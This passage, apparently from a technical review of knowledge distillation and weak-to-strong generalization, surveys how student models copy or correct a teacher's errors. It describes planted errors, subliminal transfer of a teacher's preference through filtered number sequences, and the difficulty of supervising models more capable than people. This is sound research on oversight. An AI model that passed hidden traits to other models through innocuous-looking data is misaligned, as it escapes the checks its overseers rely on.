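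Less training alone does not explain how the student differs from the teacher. A model trained directly on the original labels until it fits 90% of the first direction, which takes time 2.33, fits 21% of the second. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that whenever student and teacher have fit a stronger direction equally well, the student has fit any weaker one less. Distillation therefore strengthens gradient descent's existing bias toward stronger directions.

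Whether that is good depends on what the weak direction contains. Suppose the original labels have a component of size 1 in each direction, and the one in the first direction is real. The component in the second direction could be noise, in which case a perfect model would ignore it, or signal, in which case a perfect model would fit all of it. The squared errors are:

| Model | First direction fitted | Second direction fitted | Error if the second is noise | Error if the second is signal |
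|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, time 3 | 95% | 26% | 0.070 | 0.55 |
| Student, time 3 | 90% | 7% | 0.014 | 0.88 |
| Trained directly, time 2.33 | 90% | 21% | 0.053 | 0.64 |

The student has a fifth of its teacher's error if the weak direction is noise, but 60% more error than its teacher if that direction is signal. The training labels are identical in both cases, so the student learns the same thing either way. If it trained forever, its second factor would reach 1 and it would become an exact copy of the teacher, with the same error.

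Real networks are not linear, so Nagarajan and colleagues checked whether small ones behave similarly. In networks that classified handwritten digits, the students' weights moved faster than the teachers' along the stronger directions. They then deliberately mislabeled part of CIFAR-100. Earlier work had linked wrong labels to the weak directions. Gradient descent fits such labels slowly because each one conflicts with the correct labels of similar images. The teacher had low confidence on the mislabeled images, and the student had even lower confidence. A ResNet-56 student gained 3% in accuracy over an identical teacher. The same preference for strong directions could therefore produce both the student's exaggerated confidence and its better accuracy.

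They also found a case where it does harm. They trained one ResNet-56 teacher until it classified every CIFAR-100 training image correctly, and another that classified only half of them correctly. Distillation improved on the first teacher's accuracy but lowered accuracy with the second. Switching the student to the correct labels partway through training helped with the second teacher and hurt with the first. They think the second teacher had not finished learning some directions that matter, and the student learned even less of them. They suggest the same thing happens on ImageNet, where a ResNet-18 teacher gets only 78% of its own training images right and self-distillation lowers accuracy. This can't fully explain the ImageNet results, since the single-teacher students of Stanton and colleagues did slightly better there than their teachers.

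### Repeated copies and better-tuned teachers

An explicit preference for simple functions has much the same effect as limited time. *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett, 2020) gave the first mathematical analysis of self-distillation for models trained with regularization, a penalty on complicated functions. Such a model builds its predictions from basis functions, and training multiplies each one's coefficient by d/(c + d), where c is the strength of the penalty and d is larger for basis functions that the penalty favors.

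Every round of self-distillation multiplies the coefficients again. With c fixed at 0.1, a basis function with d = 1 keeps 91% of its coefficient in the first model, and one with d = 0.1 keeps 50%. These figures fall to 83% and 25% in the first student, and to 56% and 1.6% after five rounds. In the paper's setting, c also changes from round to round. The first few rounds can remove noise, but later ones remove more and more of the signal, until the model predicts zero everywhere.

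Mobahi and colleagues illustrated this with noisy points from a sine curve. Self-distillation first brought the fitted curve closer to the true one and then flattened it, and after the third round the next solution would have collapsed. They also trained long chains of students on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with each student learning from the one before. Test accuracy likewise rose at first and then declined, while accuracy on the original training labels fell as the rounds went on.

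Mobahi and colleagues also argued that self-distillation has the opposite effect to early stopping, whereas Nagarajan and colleagues say it amplifies early stopping. The two papers mean different things by early stopping. For Mobahi and colleagues, it means accepting a larger error on the training labels, which raises c. However large c becomes, a single round can't reduce the weaker coefficient in the example below a tenth of the stronger one, but repeated distillation can make that fraction as small as we like. For Nagarajan and colleagues, early stopping means running gradient descent for less time, which does favor the strong directions. Their conclusion applies to the way people actually train neural networks.

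Stopping early can also help a strong student of a weak teacher. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies two-layer networks with a random first layer and a trained second layer. The teacher learns perfectly from correct answers, so its only flaw is having too few neurons. The student has unlimited neurons and trains on the teacher's outputs by the same rule as before, with the factor 1 − exp(−λt) in each direction. If the student stops too soon, it has not yet learned the target, but if it trains too long, it copies the teacher's error, which is mostly in weaker directions. In between, its error can be as small as roughly the square of the teacher's. With the target's size set to 1, a teacher error of 0.01 would allow a student error of around 0.0001.

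That is the best case, in which the whole target lies in directions that the student learns at the same speed. If two parts of the target take different times to learn, the student may have to start copying errors in one before it has learned the other. In one such example in the paper, the student's error can shrink only to about the teacher's error raised to the power 5/3. If part of the target is beyond the teacher's capacity, the student never learns that part, because the teacher's labels hardly contain it. In that case, stopping at the right time can improve on the teacher by at most a constant factor. These results rest on an unproved assumption that a set of simpler formulas accurately describes the random networks, although the formulas closely match simulations.

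A student also improves less on a teacher that was already well tuned. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, studied how fast error falls as the amount of data grows. When noise dominates a badly tuned teacher's error, a student with the right size and regularization can always improve on the teacher's rate. It can even reach the best possible rate when the teacher's error doesn't fall at all. But if the teacher's settings were already optimal, no student in this model can improve the rate. Much of the student's advantage in these models comes from correcting a mistake in the teacher's training.

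Moniri and Hassani (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. In ridge regression, a form of regularized linear regression, a student can make up for a teacher that used too little regularization. When the teacher was tuned optimally, the student could beat it only if the student's features, the quantities it computes from each input, suited the task well enough. They also describe a student that learns the easy features of a task from its teacher and gets harder ones, which the teacher can't capture, from its own earlier training. That earlier training lets the student recover something missing from the labels, unlike the student that Oliveira and Paquette studied.

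### Errors that the student cannot express

The features that a student starts with also limit which of its teacher's errors it can copy. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turned this into a theorem. They consider a student whose features are fixed and which learns only how to combine them. The theorem measures error as the average squared difference from the target, meaning the correct answers, and it defines *misfit* as the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the teacher's. It states that

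student error ≤ teacher error − misfit

Thus the student improves on its teacher by at least the amount by which it fails to match it. The theorem makes no assumption about how the teacher works, but it makes three about the student:

- The functions that the student can express form a convex set, which means that if it can express two functions, it can also express any weighted average of them.
- The target is one of those functions.
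- Training finds the function in the set with the smallest possible misfit, measured over all inputs and not just a sample.

The proof is a short piece of geometry. Treat the teacher w, the student s and the target g as points, and write ‖a − b‖² for the average squared difference between two functions and ⟨a, b⟩ for the average of their product. Expanding the square gives

‖w − g‖² = ‖w − s‖² + ‖s − g‖² + 2⟨w − s, s − g⟩

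The left side is the teacher's error, and the first two terms on the right are the misfit and the student's error. The theorem follows if the last term can't be negative. To see why it can't, move the student a small fraction t of the way toward the target. Because the set is convex and contains the target, the student can express this new function as well. Its misfit is

‖w − s‖² + 2t⟨w − s, s − g⟩ + t²‖s − g‖²

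The original student had the smallest possible misfit, so the last two terms can't add up to less than zero. When t is tiny, the t² term is negligible next to the t term, so ⟨w − s, s − g⟩ can't be negative.

Suppose the teacher is 3 units from the target in a direction that the student can express and 4 units from it in a direction that the student can't. By Pythagoras, the teacher's squared error is 3² + 4² = 25. The student copies the first part of the error but can't copy the second, so its squared error is 9. Its misfit and its gain over the teacher are both 16.

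Now suppose that the teacher was right about the second direction. The target lies 4 units outside what the student can express, so the teacher's error is 9. The student gets the same labels as before and learns the same function, with the same misfit of 16. But the part of the labels it fails to copy is now correct, so its error is 9 + 16 = 25. The only difference between the two cases is whether the second assumption holds, so the misfit can't show whether a student has improved unless someone has verified that assumption.

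Charikar and colleagues also prove a version with weaker assumptions. If the student can only get within a squared distance ε of the target, and trains on n examples, the inequality still holds with extra terms. Some grow with √ε, and others shrink with the fourth root of n. An ε of 0.01 adds a term on the order of 0.1, which could easily exceed the gain, and halving the terms that depend on n takes 16 times as many examples. In their experiments on synthetic and real data, though, the gain closely matched the misfit.

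The convexity assumption is reasonable for a student that trains only a final linear layer and predicts a number. It generally fails when training changes the whole network, because a single network of the same size usually can't produce the average of two networks' predictions. It fails even for a simple classifier, because no single final layer can produce the average of the probabilities from two final layers. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, avoid this problem by training a weighted average of many final layers, with an error term that shrinks to zero as the number of layers grows. About 100 final layers were enough in their experiments.

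Their result covers classification, with cross-entropy as the error and KL divergence as the misfit. The student has to minimize the reverse KL, KL(q‖p), whereas ordinary distillation minimizes the forward KL. Yao and colleagues also favored the reverse direction for weak teachers, though for a different reason.

### Mistakes that conflict with similar inputs

The misfit theorem may be of little use for a large network, which can express almost any function, including its teacher's mistakes. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, rely on a weaker limit, which is that a good student tends to give similar inputs the same answer. A student that does this can't copy a mistake without also making mistakes on similar inputs that the teacher labeled correctly.

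They give the example of a teacher that follows two rules. It labels a review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible", and it leaves the rest unlabeled. A student that only looks at which words are present can match these labels perfectly by giving weight to those two words alone. It then repeats every mistake the rules make and learns nothing about other reviews. A student that starts from SentenceBERT, a network that represents sentences with similar meanings in similar ways, is more accurate than the rules and is also reasonably accurate on reviews that contain neither word. SentenceBERT represents "an incredible waste of time" much like other complaints, most of which have the right label, so the student can label it negative even though the rules call it positive.

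The formal condition is *expansion*. Take a large set of inputs that the teacher labeled correctly, and collect all their neighbors, the inputs that count as similar to them. Expansion with constant c means that these neighbors include more than c times as large a share of the mislabeled inputs. For example, with c = 0.5, the neighbors of 60% of the correctly labeled inputs must include more than 30% of the mislabeled ones. If the student gives every input the same answer as its neighbors, and doesn't disagree with the teacher too often, then within each class

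student error ≤ disagreement + α(1 − 3c/2)

where α is the teacher's error rate. Suppose α is 20% and c is 0.5. The last term is then 5%, so a student that disagrees with its teacher on 10% of inputs has an error rate of at most 15%. Its improvement is certain as long as it disagrees on fewer than 15%.

The bound also implies that the student can't be an exact copy of its teacher. The teacher gets 20% of inputs wrong, so a student that disagreed with it on only 2% would get at least 18% wrong, but the bound allows that student at most 7%. Both limits can hold only if the student disagrees with the teacher on at least 7.5% of inputs.

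The misfit theorem and this bound are compatible, even though disagreement appears to help in the first and hurt in the second. In both, the student trains to match its teacher as closely as it can, and some disagreement remains because the student's own limits prevent a closer match. In the misfit theorem, no other disagreement remains. Lang and colleagues also allow for students that disagree more than their limits require, and their bound assumes this extra disagreement is as harmful as it could be.

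The same tendency makes the student wrong when the teacher has labeled an exception correctly. A retina with one tiny lesion may look almost identical to thousands of healthy ones, and a student that treats them all alike will label it healthy even when a doctor saw the lesion. Lang and colleagues prove that expansion can be checked from a finite sample, and they report limited evidence that it holds on real data. But expansion is defined by which of the teacher's labels are correct, so unlabeled data alone is not enough to check it.

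### When more of the teacher's labels do harm

The number of examples a student has can also limit which functions it can express. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, isolated this effect in linear regression. Teacher and student have the same p adjustable weights, follow the same training rule and train until they fit their labels exactly, without regularization or early stopping. The student gets m new inputs labeled by the teacher.

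If m is at least p, the labels determine all the student's weights, and it copies its teacher exactly. If m is smaller, many sets of weights fit the labels, and the training rule picks the smallest, which is the part of the teacher's weights that lies in the directions spanned by the m inputs. With p = 1,000 and m = 300, the student keeps 30% of the teacher on average, but more in directions where the inputs vary strongly. As m grows, the student picks up more of the teacher's knowledge and more of its noise.

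The number of labels that helps depends on how quickly the variance falls from one direction to the next. Zeinalpour and Najafi assume that the i-th direction has variance i⁻ᵃ, and analyze what happens as p becomes very large. If a is between 1 and 2, the student beats a noisy teacher at any fixed ratio m/p below 1. If a is somewhat larger than 2, the student does so only if the ratio is above a critical value, because a smaller sample loses too much signal. With enough noise, the helpful values of m can split into two separate ranges, one with only a few labels and one close to p.

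Similarly, Stanton and colleagues' CIFAR-100 student lost its advantage over its teacher as they added synthetic images. Their student was a deep network, so the theory doesn't strictly apply, but in both cases the additional labels mainly made the student a closer copy of its teacher.

Zeinalpour and Najafi also studied a student with more features than its teacher. If labels are scarcer than features, the student beats its teacher only when the number of labels falls within a limited range. If features are scarcer, the student needs a minimum number of them to beat its teacher, and extra labels then help because they only reduce the randomness in its estimates. So giving a student fewer of its teacher's labels doesn't always help. Extra labels do harm when the shortage of labels had kept the student from learning the teacher's errors. Zeinalpour and Najafi say that Busbridge and colleagues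 found this pattern in language models in 2025.

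## Which of a teacher's errors a student copies

In these models, a student tends to copy errors that follow a pattern it can learn, but not errors that are scattered or that conflict with the answers for similar inputs. Experiments on real networks again need controls, to show which errors a student copied from its teacher and which it would have made anyway.

### Agreement on right and wrong answers

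Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, trained 4,189 models on images, sounds and text to make this separation. Each student minimized a weighted sum of two losses, one against the correct labels (weight 1 − α) and one against the teacher's probabilities (weight α). In most experiments, teacher and student had the same architecture and started from the same random weights.

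The experiment compared the students with two controls. The first started from the teacher's initial weights and trained on the correct labels instead of the teacher's outputs, with the examples in a different order. The second trained exactly like a distilled student, except that a uniform distribution, which gives every answer the same probability, replaced the teacher's. Its labels were as soft as possible but contained no information about the teacher.

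Mason-Williams and colleagues then measured agreement separately on the inputs the teacher got right and those it got wrong, and subtracted the control's agreement from the student's:

Δright = student's agreement − control's agreement, where the teacher is right

Δwrong = student's agreement − control's agreement, where the teacher is wrong

In the earlier example with 1,000 inputs, the student agreed with its teacher on 750 of the 800 inputs the teacher got right and on 100 of the 200 it got wrong. If a control agreed with the teacher on 740 of those 800 and 80 of those 200, Δright would be 10/800, or 1.25 points, and Δwrong would be 20/200, or 10 points.

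The table gives results for one teacher in each setting, with α = 0.9 for the distilled students. The last column shows the best uniform control at any α.

| Task | Agreement, no teacher | Agreement, distilled | Accuracy, no teacher | Accuracy, distilled | Accuracy, uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 95.5% | 95.8% | 95.2% | 95.4% | 95.7% |
| TinyImageNet | 84.7% | 84.9% | 60.5% | 60.5% | 60.7% |
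| TinyImageNet, altered images | 80.4% | 86.4% | 64.0% | 64.2% | 65.7% |
| Spoken words | 85.6% | 88.6% | 87.0% | 88.4% | 89.2% |
| Shakespeare, next character | 75.4% | 81.8% | 57.4% | 58.1% | 57.8% |

The uniform control was the most accurate in four of the five rows, so softer labels can explain the gains there without any knowledge from the teacher. Distillation did better on Shakespeare, and also on ImageNet, where a smaller student reached 70.3% with a teacher and 68.4% with uniform labels. Lanzillotta and colleagues found that softening labels uniformly gained very little, but most of their students had far less data than the teacher. The students here had as much data as the teacher, which left the teacher less to add.

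Students copied more when the teacher's labels differed more from the correct ones. The first TinyImageNet teacher classified 99.98% of its training images correctly, so its labels added almost nothing to the correct ones. Randomly altering the images lowered the teacher's training accuracy to 84% but raised its test accuracy from 60.5% to 63.9%. Students of this better teacher copied more of its errors. Δwrong rose from about 0.2 points to about 12, far more than Δright did.

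The same imbalance appeared in nearly every setting where students copied substantially. On Shakespeare, Δwrong reached 10 points and Δright just over 2. For a student with half the teacher's width, the highest values were 6.3 and 1.9. Raising the temperature from 1 to 4 reduced these to 2.2 and 0.1, so the student copied less but the imbalance remained. Widening the students from 10% to 100% of the teacher's width multiplied Δright by about 2.4 and Δwrong by more than 5. Burns and colleagues, by contrast, found that larger students of weak teachers copied fewer errors.

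Mason-Williams and colleagues conclude that distillation passes on a teacher's errors disproportionately, and they consider this a safety concern.

### Room for more agreement

Δwrong could be larger than Δright only because a control already agrees with the teacher on nearly everything the teacher gets right, which leaves Δright little room to grow. Mason-Williams and colleagues don't discuss this limit, but we can partly check for it using their averages.

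On house numbers, the teacher and the control without a teacher are both 95.2% accurate and disagree on 4.5% of images. Because their accuracies are equal, the control's new errors make up at most half the disagreements, or 2.25% of all images. The control therefore disagrees with the teacher on at most 2.4% of the images the teacher gets right, but on at least 47% of those the teacher gets wrong. A student that removed a tenth of the disagreements in each group would have a Δright of at most 0.24 points and a Δwrong of at least 4.7. By this measure, the student would appear strongly biased toward copying errors, even though it had copied right and wrong answers equally well.

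On Shakespeare, the answer depends on how common the control's new errors were, which the averages don't determine. They could be up to about 12% of all characters. If they were that common, the distilled student removed about a third of the disagreements where the teacher was wrong but only about a tenth of those where it was right, which would be a real bias toward errors. If they were below 5%, the student removed a larger share of the disagreements where the teacher was right. Publishing the agreement rates for each group, not only the differences, would settle this.

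The extra shared errors on Shakespeare also did little harm to accuracy. They occurred on roughly 4% of all characters, but the distilled student was 0.7 points more accurate than the control, and its corrections fell by only about half a point. Most of the extra shared errors must therefore have replaced other wrong answers.

The correct labels are another likely source of the imbalance. Students and controls all trained on them, so they could learn the right answers without the teacher, but not the teacher's particular errors. Mason-Williams and colleagues offer a related explanation. If the teacher assigns probability p to a wrong answer and the student assigns it q, the gradient on the student's score for that answer is q − αp. Training stops lowering the score once q falls to αp, so the student keeps some of the probability the teacher gave the wrong answer. This explains why errors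 pass to the student, but not why they pass more readily than right answers.

Their most direct evidence of copying comes from training a teacher on Shakespeare with every "the" changed to "tha", then counting how its students completed "th" in ordinary text. Students that gave the teacher high weight (α = 0.9) wrote "tha" 436 times and "the" 344 times, close to the teacher's 454 and 285. Controls without a teacher wrote "tha" 106 times, presumably often as the start of "that", and "the" 665 times. At α = 0.1, the students were no different from the controls. So a student can learn a systematic error even when it also sees the correct labels, if the teacher has enough weight. But they didn't plant an improvement as well, so the experiment can't show whether errors pass to students more easily than good habits.

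### When the student writes the training text

Mason-Williams and colleagues trained their students on existing text, using forward KL. In *on-policy distillation*, a common way to train language models, the student writes its own responses and the teacher grades every token. The student therefore gets corrections in the situations it reaches, including those that follow from its own mistakes. *ErrOPD* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested which errors this method passes on.

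In Li and colleagues' main task, a model scored eight items, such as products found by a shopping query, and returned the scores as a list. They fine-tuned teachers on lists of which about 20% ended after the seventh item, and the teachers then ended 19% to 22% of their own lists one item early. Li and colleagues distilled six students from four model families for 42 training steps, once with forward KL and once with reverse KL, using text the student generated in both cases. The students ended their lists one item early at most once in about 800 samples.

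Forward KL raised the students' error rates by 13 to 23 percentage points, while reverse KL raised them by less than 0.05 points in every family. The same difference appeared when teachers repeated an item and, on a database task, when they wrote LIMIT 2 where the query needed LIMIT 1.

Students trained with forward KL sometimes learned where the teacher went wrong but not what it wrote next. One teacher added a fixed sentence after some of its database queries. Its forward-KL students also learned to continue past the end of the query, but none of the 1,444 samples where they did this contained the teacher's sentence. Most of the training text came from students that had stopped correctly, so the students got little training on how the teacher's sentence continued.

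### Why reverse KL is slow to pass on rare errors

In reverse-KL on-policy distillation, each token v that the student writes earns a credit

A(v) = log p(v) − log q(v)

where p(v) is the teacher's probability and q(v) the student's. The credit is positive if the teacher finds the token more likely than the student does. But a token earns credit only when the student writes it, so on average the student's score for v changes in proportion to

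q(v) × (A(v) − Ā)

where Ā is the average credit over the student's choices. If the student almost never writes a token, q(v) is tiny and the score hardly moves, however much the teacher favors it. This factor is not just a matter of luck in sampling. It remains when the trainer computes the exact reverse KL over the whole vocabulary.

For a choice between an error and one correct alternative, let p and q be the teacher's and student's probabilities of the error, and η the learning rate. The student's log-odds of making the error, log(q/(1 − q)), change at these rates:

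reverse KL: 2ηq(1 − q) × (teacher's log-odds − student's log-odds)

forward KL: 2η(p − q)

Both rates are zero when q = p, so both methods lead to the teacher's error rate in the end. They differ in how fast they approach it. With a teacher that errs 20% of the time and η set to 1, the initial rates are:

| Student's error rate | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07% | 0.008 | 0.40 |
| 1% | 0.064 | 0.38 |
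| 3% | 0.122 | 0.34 |
| 10% | 0.146 | 0.20 |

When a student makes the error 0.07% of the time, forward KL pushes it about 50 times as strongly as reverse KL does. At an error rate of 10%, the two pushes are similar in strength.

To test whether the size of this push really caused the difference, Li and colleagues changed it directly. They computed the exact reverse-KL gradient and, only at the point where the student decides whether to end the list after the seventh item, scaled it to the size of the forward-KL gradient. Its direction stayed the same, as did the gradients everywhere else. They did this with one Qwen3 student and one Llama student:

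| Training | Qwen3 error rate | Llama error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.05% | 0% |
| Reverse KL, enlarged at the decision | 20.5% | 24.1% |
| Forward KL | 17.1% | 20.5% |
| Forward KL, reduced at the decision | 8.8% | 0% |

Enlarging one gradient was enough to pass the error to the student. Shrinking forward KL's gradient at the same point to the size of reverse KL's halved the transfer on Qwen3 and stopped it on Llama. Training on other tokens must have caused some of the Qwen3 student's change, since all decisions share the same weights.

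The size of the overall update can't explain the contrast. At ten times the usual learning rate, reverse KL changed the weights slightly more than forward KL did. But after 42 steps it had raised the error rate by 0.1 points in five runs, compared with 22.9 points for forward KL. The formula is only a rough guide, since it predicted a rise of 9.3 points in that experiment. It correctly predicts which method passes on the error and what rate the student approaches, but not how long this takes.

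The factor applies to any rare behavior, right or wrong. The formula implies that reverse KL should be equally slow to pass on a good habit that the student lacks, though Li and colleagues did not test this. If so, using reverse KL with weak teachers, as Yao and colleagues advocate, has a drawback, because a student protected from rare errors would also be slow to learn rare skills.

### When reverse KL passes errors on

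The protection is often temporary. When Li and colleagues continued training for 210 steps, three of eight Qwen3 runs learned the error and ended close to the teacher's rate, while the other five stayed near zero. All five runs that used the exact reverse KL learned it. The result also varied by model family. On the same task, two of eight Olmo 3 runs and one of 24 Llama runs learned the error.

A student that rarely makes the error at first can quickly learn to make it more often. In Qwen3 students, an error rate that started at 0.11% rose by 11.7 points within 42 steps, while one that started at 0.05% rose by only 1.0. For a larger Qwen3.5 student, the threshold for this fast learning was between 0.09% and 0.33%. Someone who checks a few hundred samples before distillation could easily miss an error this rare.

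A student can also pick up a teacher's rare error while learning to correct a common error of its own. Li and colleagues built a student that often continued past the eighth item, where it should have stopped, but never stopped early. They used reverse KL to train it on a teacher with a planted error, which was that it occasionally stopped early. The student learned not to overrun, but its rate of stopping early rose by 9 points. Training on a teacher without the planted error corrected the overrun just as well and caused no early stopping.

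Errors planted at a single decision may not represent everything a student can pick up. In a mathematics experiment with about 57 times as much training, a student trained with reverse KL picked up phrases the teacher used naturally, including 1,248 that did not appear in 1,024 initial samples from the student. The student closed a median of 97% of the gap between its initial use of these phrases and the teacher's.

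Common tests can miss a copied error. Many evaluations use greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most probable token. If a student ends the list early 20% of the time, continuing is still more probable, so its greedy answer is correct. On Qwen3, almost all greedy outputs stayed valid, while sampled outputs contained the error at the teacher's rate. For the same reason, top-answer agreement can't detect this kind of copying. Greedy outputs did get worse for some Llama and Olmo 3 students, so greedy tests don't always miss the error. Li and colleagues still recommend testing sampled outputs as well.

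### Aiming beyond the teacher

A variant called ExOPD tries to make the student better than its teacher by extrapolation. It adds a second term to the credit for each token:

A(v) = [log p(v) − log q(v)] + (λ − 1) × [log p(v) − log q₀(v)]

Here q₀ is the student before distillation. At λ = 1 the second term disappears, leaving ordinary reverse-KL distillation. At higher values, the student gets extra reward for anything the teacher does more often than the student originally did. Its target becomes a distribution proportional to p^λ × q₀^(1−λ), which moves away from q₀ in the direction of the teacher's distribution p and goes past it.

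This helps if the teacher differs from the original student mainly by being better, but the formula also amplifies the teacher's errors. If the teacher makes an error 20% of the time and the student began at 1%, setting λ to 1.4 raises the target error rate to 47%. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, a student's error rate began at 1.3% and rose by 19.8 points with λ = 1 and by 48.1 points with λ = 1.4. For the student that had learned to stop early while unlearning the overrun, the rise was 9 points with λ = 1 and 94.6 points with λ = 1.4.

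Extrapolation didn't overcome the slow start, though. When the student almost never made the error at first, it picked the error up within 42 steps in only one run, whatever the value of λ. On competition mathematics problems, setting λ to 2 lowered accuracy by 4 to 5 points when answers were limited to 16,000 tokens and raised it by about as much when the limit was 32,000, because the student had learned to write longer answers.

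### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can even acquire a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues (2025) named this *subliminal learning*. In their best-known experiment, a teacher model with a strong preference for some animal continued sequences of numbers. The researchers removed any output that contained anything other than numbers and fine-tuned a student on the rest. The student was then more likely to name the teacher's favorite animal when asked for its own.

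Cloud and colleagues found this transfer when teacher and student came from the same model, but not when they started from independent random weights. They also gave a mathematical reason. Suppose the teacher is a slightly modified copy of the student's starting model. Under certain conditions, a small training step toward any of the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights in a direction aligned with that modification, so it can bring the student closer to the teacher on other questions too.

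Later studies differ on how general the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that freezes a model's weights and trains a small set of additional ones. In their experiments, the effect was strongest with a moderate number of additional weights and disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the system prompt. Fine-tuning on one teacher's numbers raised the share of answers that named a wolf from 8.9% to 50.4% with the model's usual system prompt, but only to 12.9% without it.

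Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find transfer when they trained all the parameters of Pythia-160M, a small model. They also replaced each number in the training data with a random one, preserving only how often each number appeared in the teacher's outputs. The new data still passed on 40% to 92% of the preference in Pythia models, though only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. The preference had therefore changed how often the teacher produced each number, and a student from the same model could learn the preference from those frequencies.

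Preferences also passed to the student through on-policy distillation with reverse KL, even though Tang and colleagues kept animal words out of the training text. Li and colleagues suggest that such traits can transfer through decisions the student makes often, much as early endings spread with the correction of overruns. This could explain why the preferences passed even though rare errors transfer slowly.

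### What a shared starting point does

Stanton and colleagues found in 2021 that giving a student its teacher's initial random weights did not make it agree with the teacher more often. In the usual subliminal learning experiment, teacher and student instead share a fully trained language model, and the teacher differs from it only by a prompt or some fine-tuning, so the results on subliminal learning do not necessarily contradict this finding. Stanton and colleagues came closer to that setup when they mixed the teacher's final weights into some students' starting weights, which brought agreement on the training images to nearly 100%.

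Tang and colleagues separated these kinds of sharing. They used versions of Pythia that differed in their initial weights, in the order of their training data, or in both, and versions of OLMo that differed in their initial weights, in the data itself, or in both. For each combination, they counted the students that named the teacher's animal with a higher probability than any control did, and measured how far that probability rose:

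| Shared by teacher and student | Pythia, students above all controls | Pythia, median rise among them | OLMo, students above all controls | OLMo, median rise among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 points | 86% | 9.6 points |
| Initial weights only | 47% | 6.0 points | 37% | 2.1 points |
| Data order (Pythia) or data (OLMo) only | 16% | 1.9 points | 48% | 3.4 points |
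| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points | 37% | 2.5 points |

Transfer was by far the strongest within a single pretrained model, but it occurred in every row, even between Pythia and OLMo. Transfer between different models counts against the argument in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) that transfer requires teacher and student to share initial weights, because only then do they have the same internal links between a preference and the numbers they produce.

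Sharing only the initial random weights, the condition closest to the 2021 test, clearly helped in Pythia but not in OLMo. Even the Pythia result is compatible with what Stanton and colleagues found, because they measured overall agreement on photographs, which could stay the same while one preference shifted by a few points.

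## Strong models trained on labels from weaker ones

A student loses more by copying its teacher's errors when it is more capable than the teacher, because it could often have found the right answer itself. Future AI systems may be more capable than the people who train them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train chatbots, people compare pairs of responses and a *reward model* learns to predict which one they prefer. Further training then favors responses that the reward model scores highly. This works as long as people can tell which response is better. Burns and colleagues imagine a model that writes so much complicated code, a million lines, that no one could check whether it is safe or does what the user asked.

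Weak-to-strong experiments imitate this situation by using a small model instead of people to label the training data for a stronger one. Researchers hope the stronger model already learned the task in pretraining, its initial training on a huge body of text, so the labels only have to show which of its abilities to use. For example, a model that can write complicated code probably also has some grasp of whether code does what a user wants.

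Such experiments may give better results than we would get when people supervise a model that knows more than they do, for two reasons. First, language models learn from text that people wrote, so they may predict people's errors much more easily than a small model's errors, and a student that can predict an error can learn to copy it. Second, that text contains much of what people know, so a student may have already read the answers to the test questions, or something close to them. A system that knows more than any person must have learned some of its knowledge in other ways, and weak labels might not bring that knowledge out.

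### The 2023 experiments

Burns and colleagues used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family that covered a ten-million-fold range of pretraining compute. They gave the models three kinds of task. The first was 22 language datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment. The second was chess puzzles, where the model had to give the best first move. The third used the data behind ChatGPT's reward models, and the student had to predict which of two responses a person preferred.

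On the language datasets, PGR was above 0.2 even with very weak teachers, and often above 0.5 for the largest students. On chess, it was close to zero with the weakest teachers and could exceed 0.4 when the teacher was only slightly weaker than the student. For any given chess teacher, PGR fell as the student grew. PGR was lowest on reward modeling, at about 0.1 and almost never above 0.2, although this task is the closest of the three to how developers train chatbots. Its "correct" answers are people's stated preferences, so even the ceiling measures agreement with human raters.

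PGR compares a student with its teacher, so it can be positive even when training has made the student worse. Some chess students with much weaker teachers found fewer of the right moves than the same model did with no puzzle training. The largest chess students improved considerably when Burns and colleagues had the weakest model teach a slightly larger one, which then taught a still larger one. The same method brought only small gains on the language tasks and none on reward modeling.

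### Learning the task first and the errors later

When the teacher was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy on reward modeling often rose and then fell, even as its fit to the teacher's labels kept improving. The fall began well before the student had seen every training example once. A model usually overfits by memorizing examples it sees repeatedly, but here every example was new, so the student must have been learning patterns that predicted the teacher's errors in general. Oliveira and Paquette's theory of early stopping describes the same sequence.

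Stopping training at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 0.05 on reward modeling and by about 0.15 on the language tasks, but finding that moment requires knowing the correct answers. On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues also tried a method that doesn't require them, stopping when the student best matched held-out weak labels, and it captured only about a third of the possible gain.

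Students shared some of their teachers' errors on all three kinds of task. Larger students agreed with their teachers less, especially where the teacher was wrong, even though they had more capacity to copy it. On a task with two possible answers, a student that doesn't share an error has corrected it, so lower agreement on the teacher's errors just means that larger students corrected more of them. A larger model would also get more of those inputs right without any teacher. Measuring how much less the larger students copied, and so how encouraging the result is for supervising very capable models, would require a control like those in the distillation studies.

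Fine-tuning students on weak labels also made the right answers easier to read from their internal activations, an improvement that the students' own answers didn't fully show. Burns and colleagues used correct labels to train a linear classifier on a model's activations. Its average accuracy was 72% with the pretrained model and 78% when they first fine-tuned that model on weak labels. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. The classifier still needed correct labels for its training, however.

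### Rewarding confident disagreement

To discourage students from copying errors, Burns and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewards a student for being confident in its own answers. On a task with two answers, this is the same as replacing the teacher's label with a mixture:

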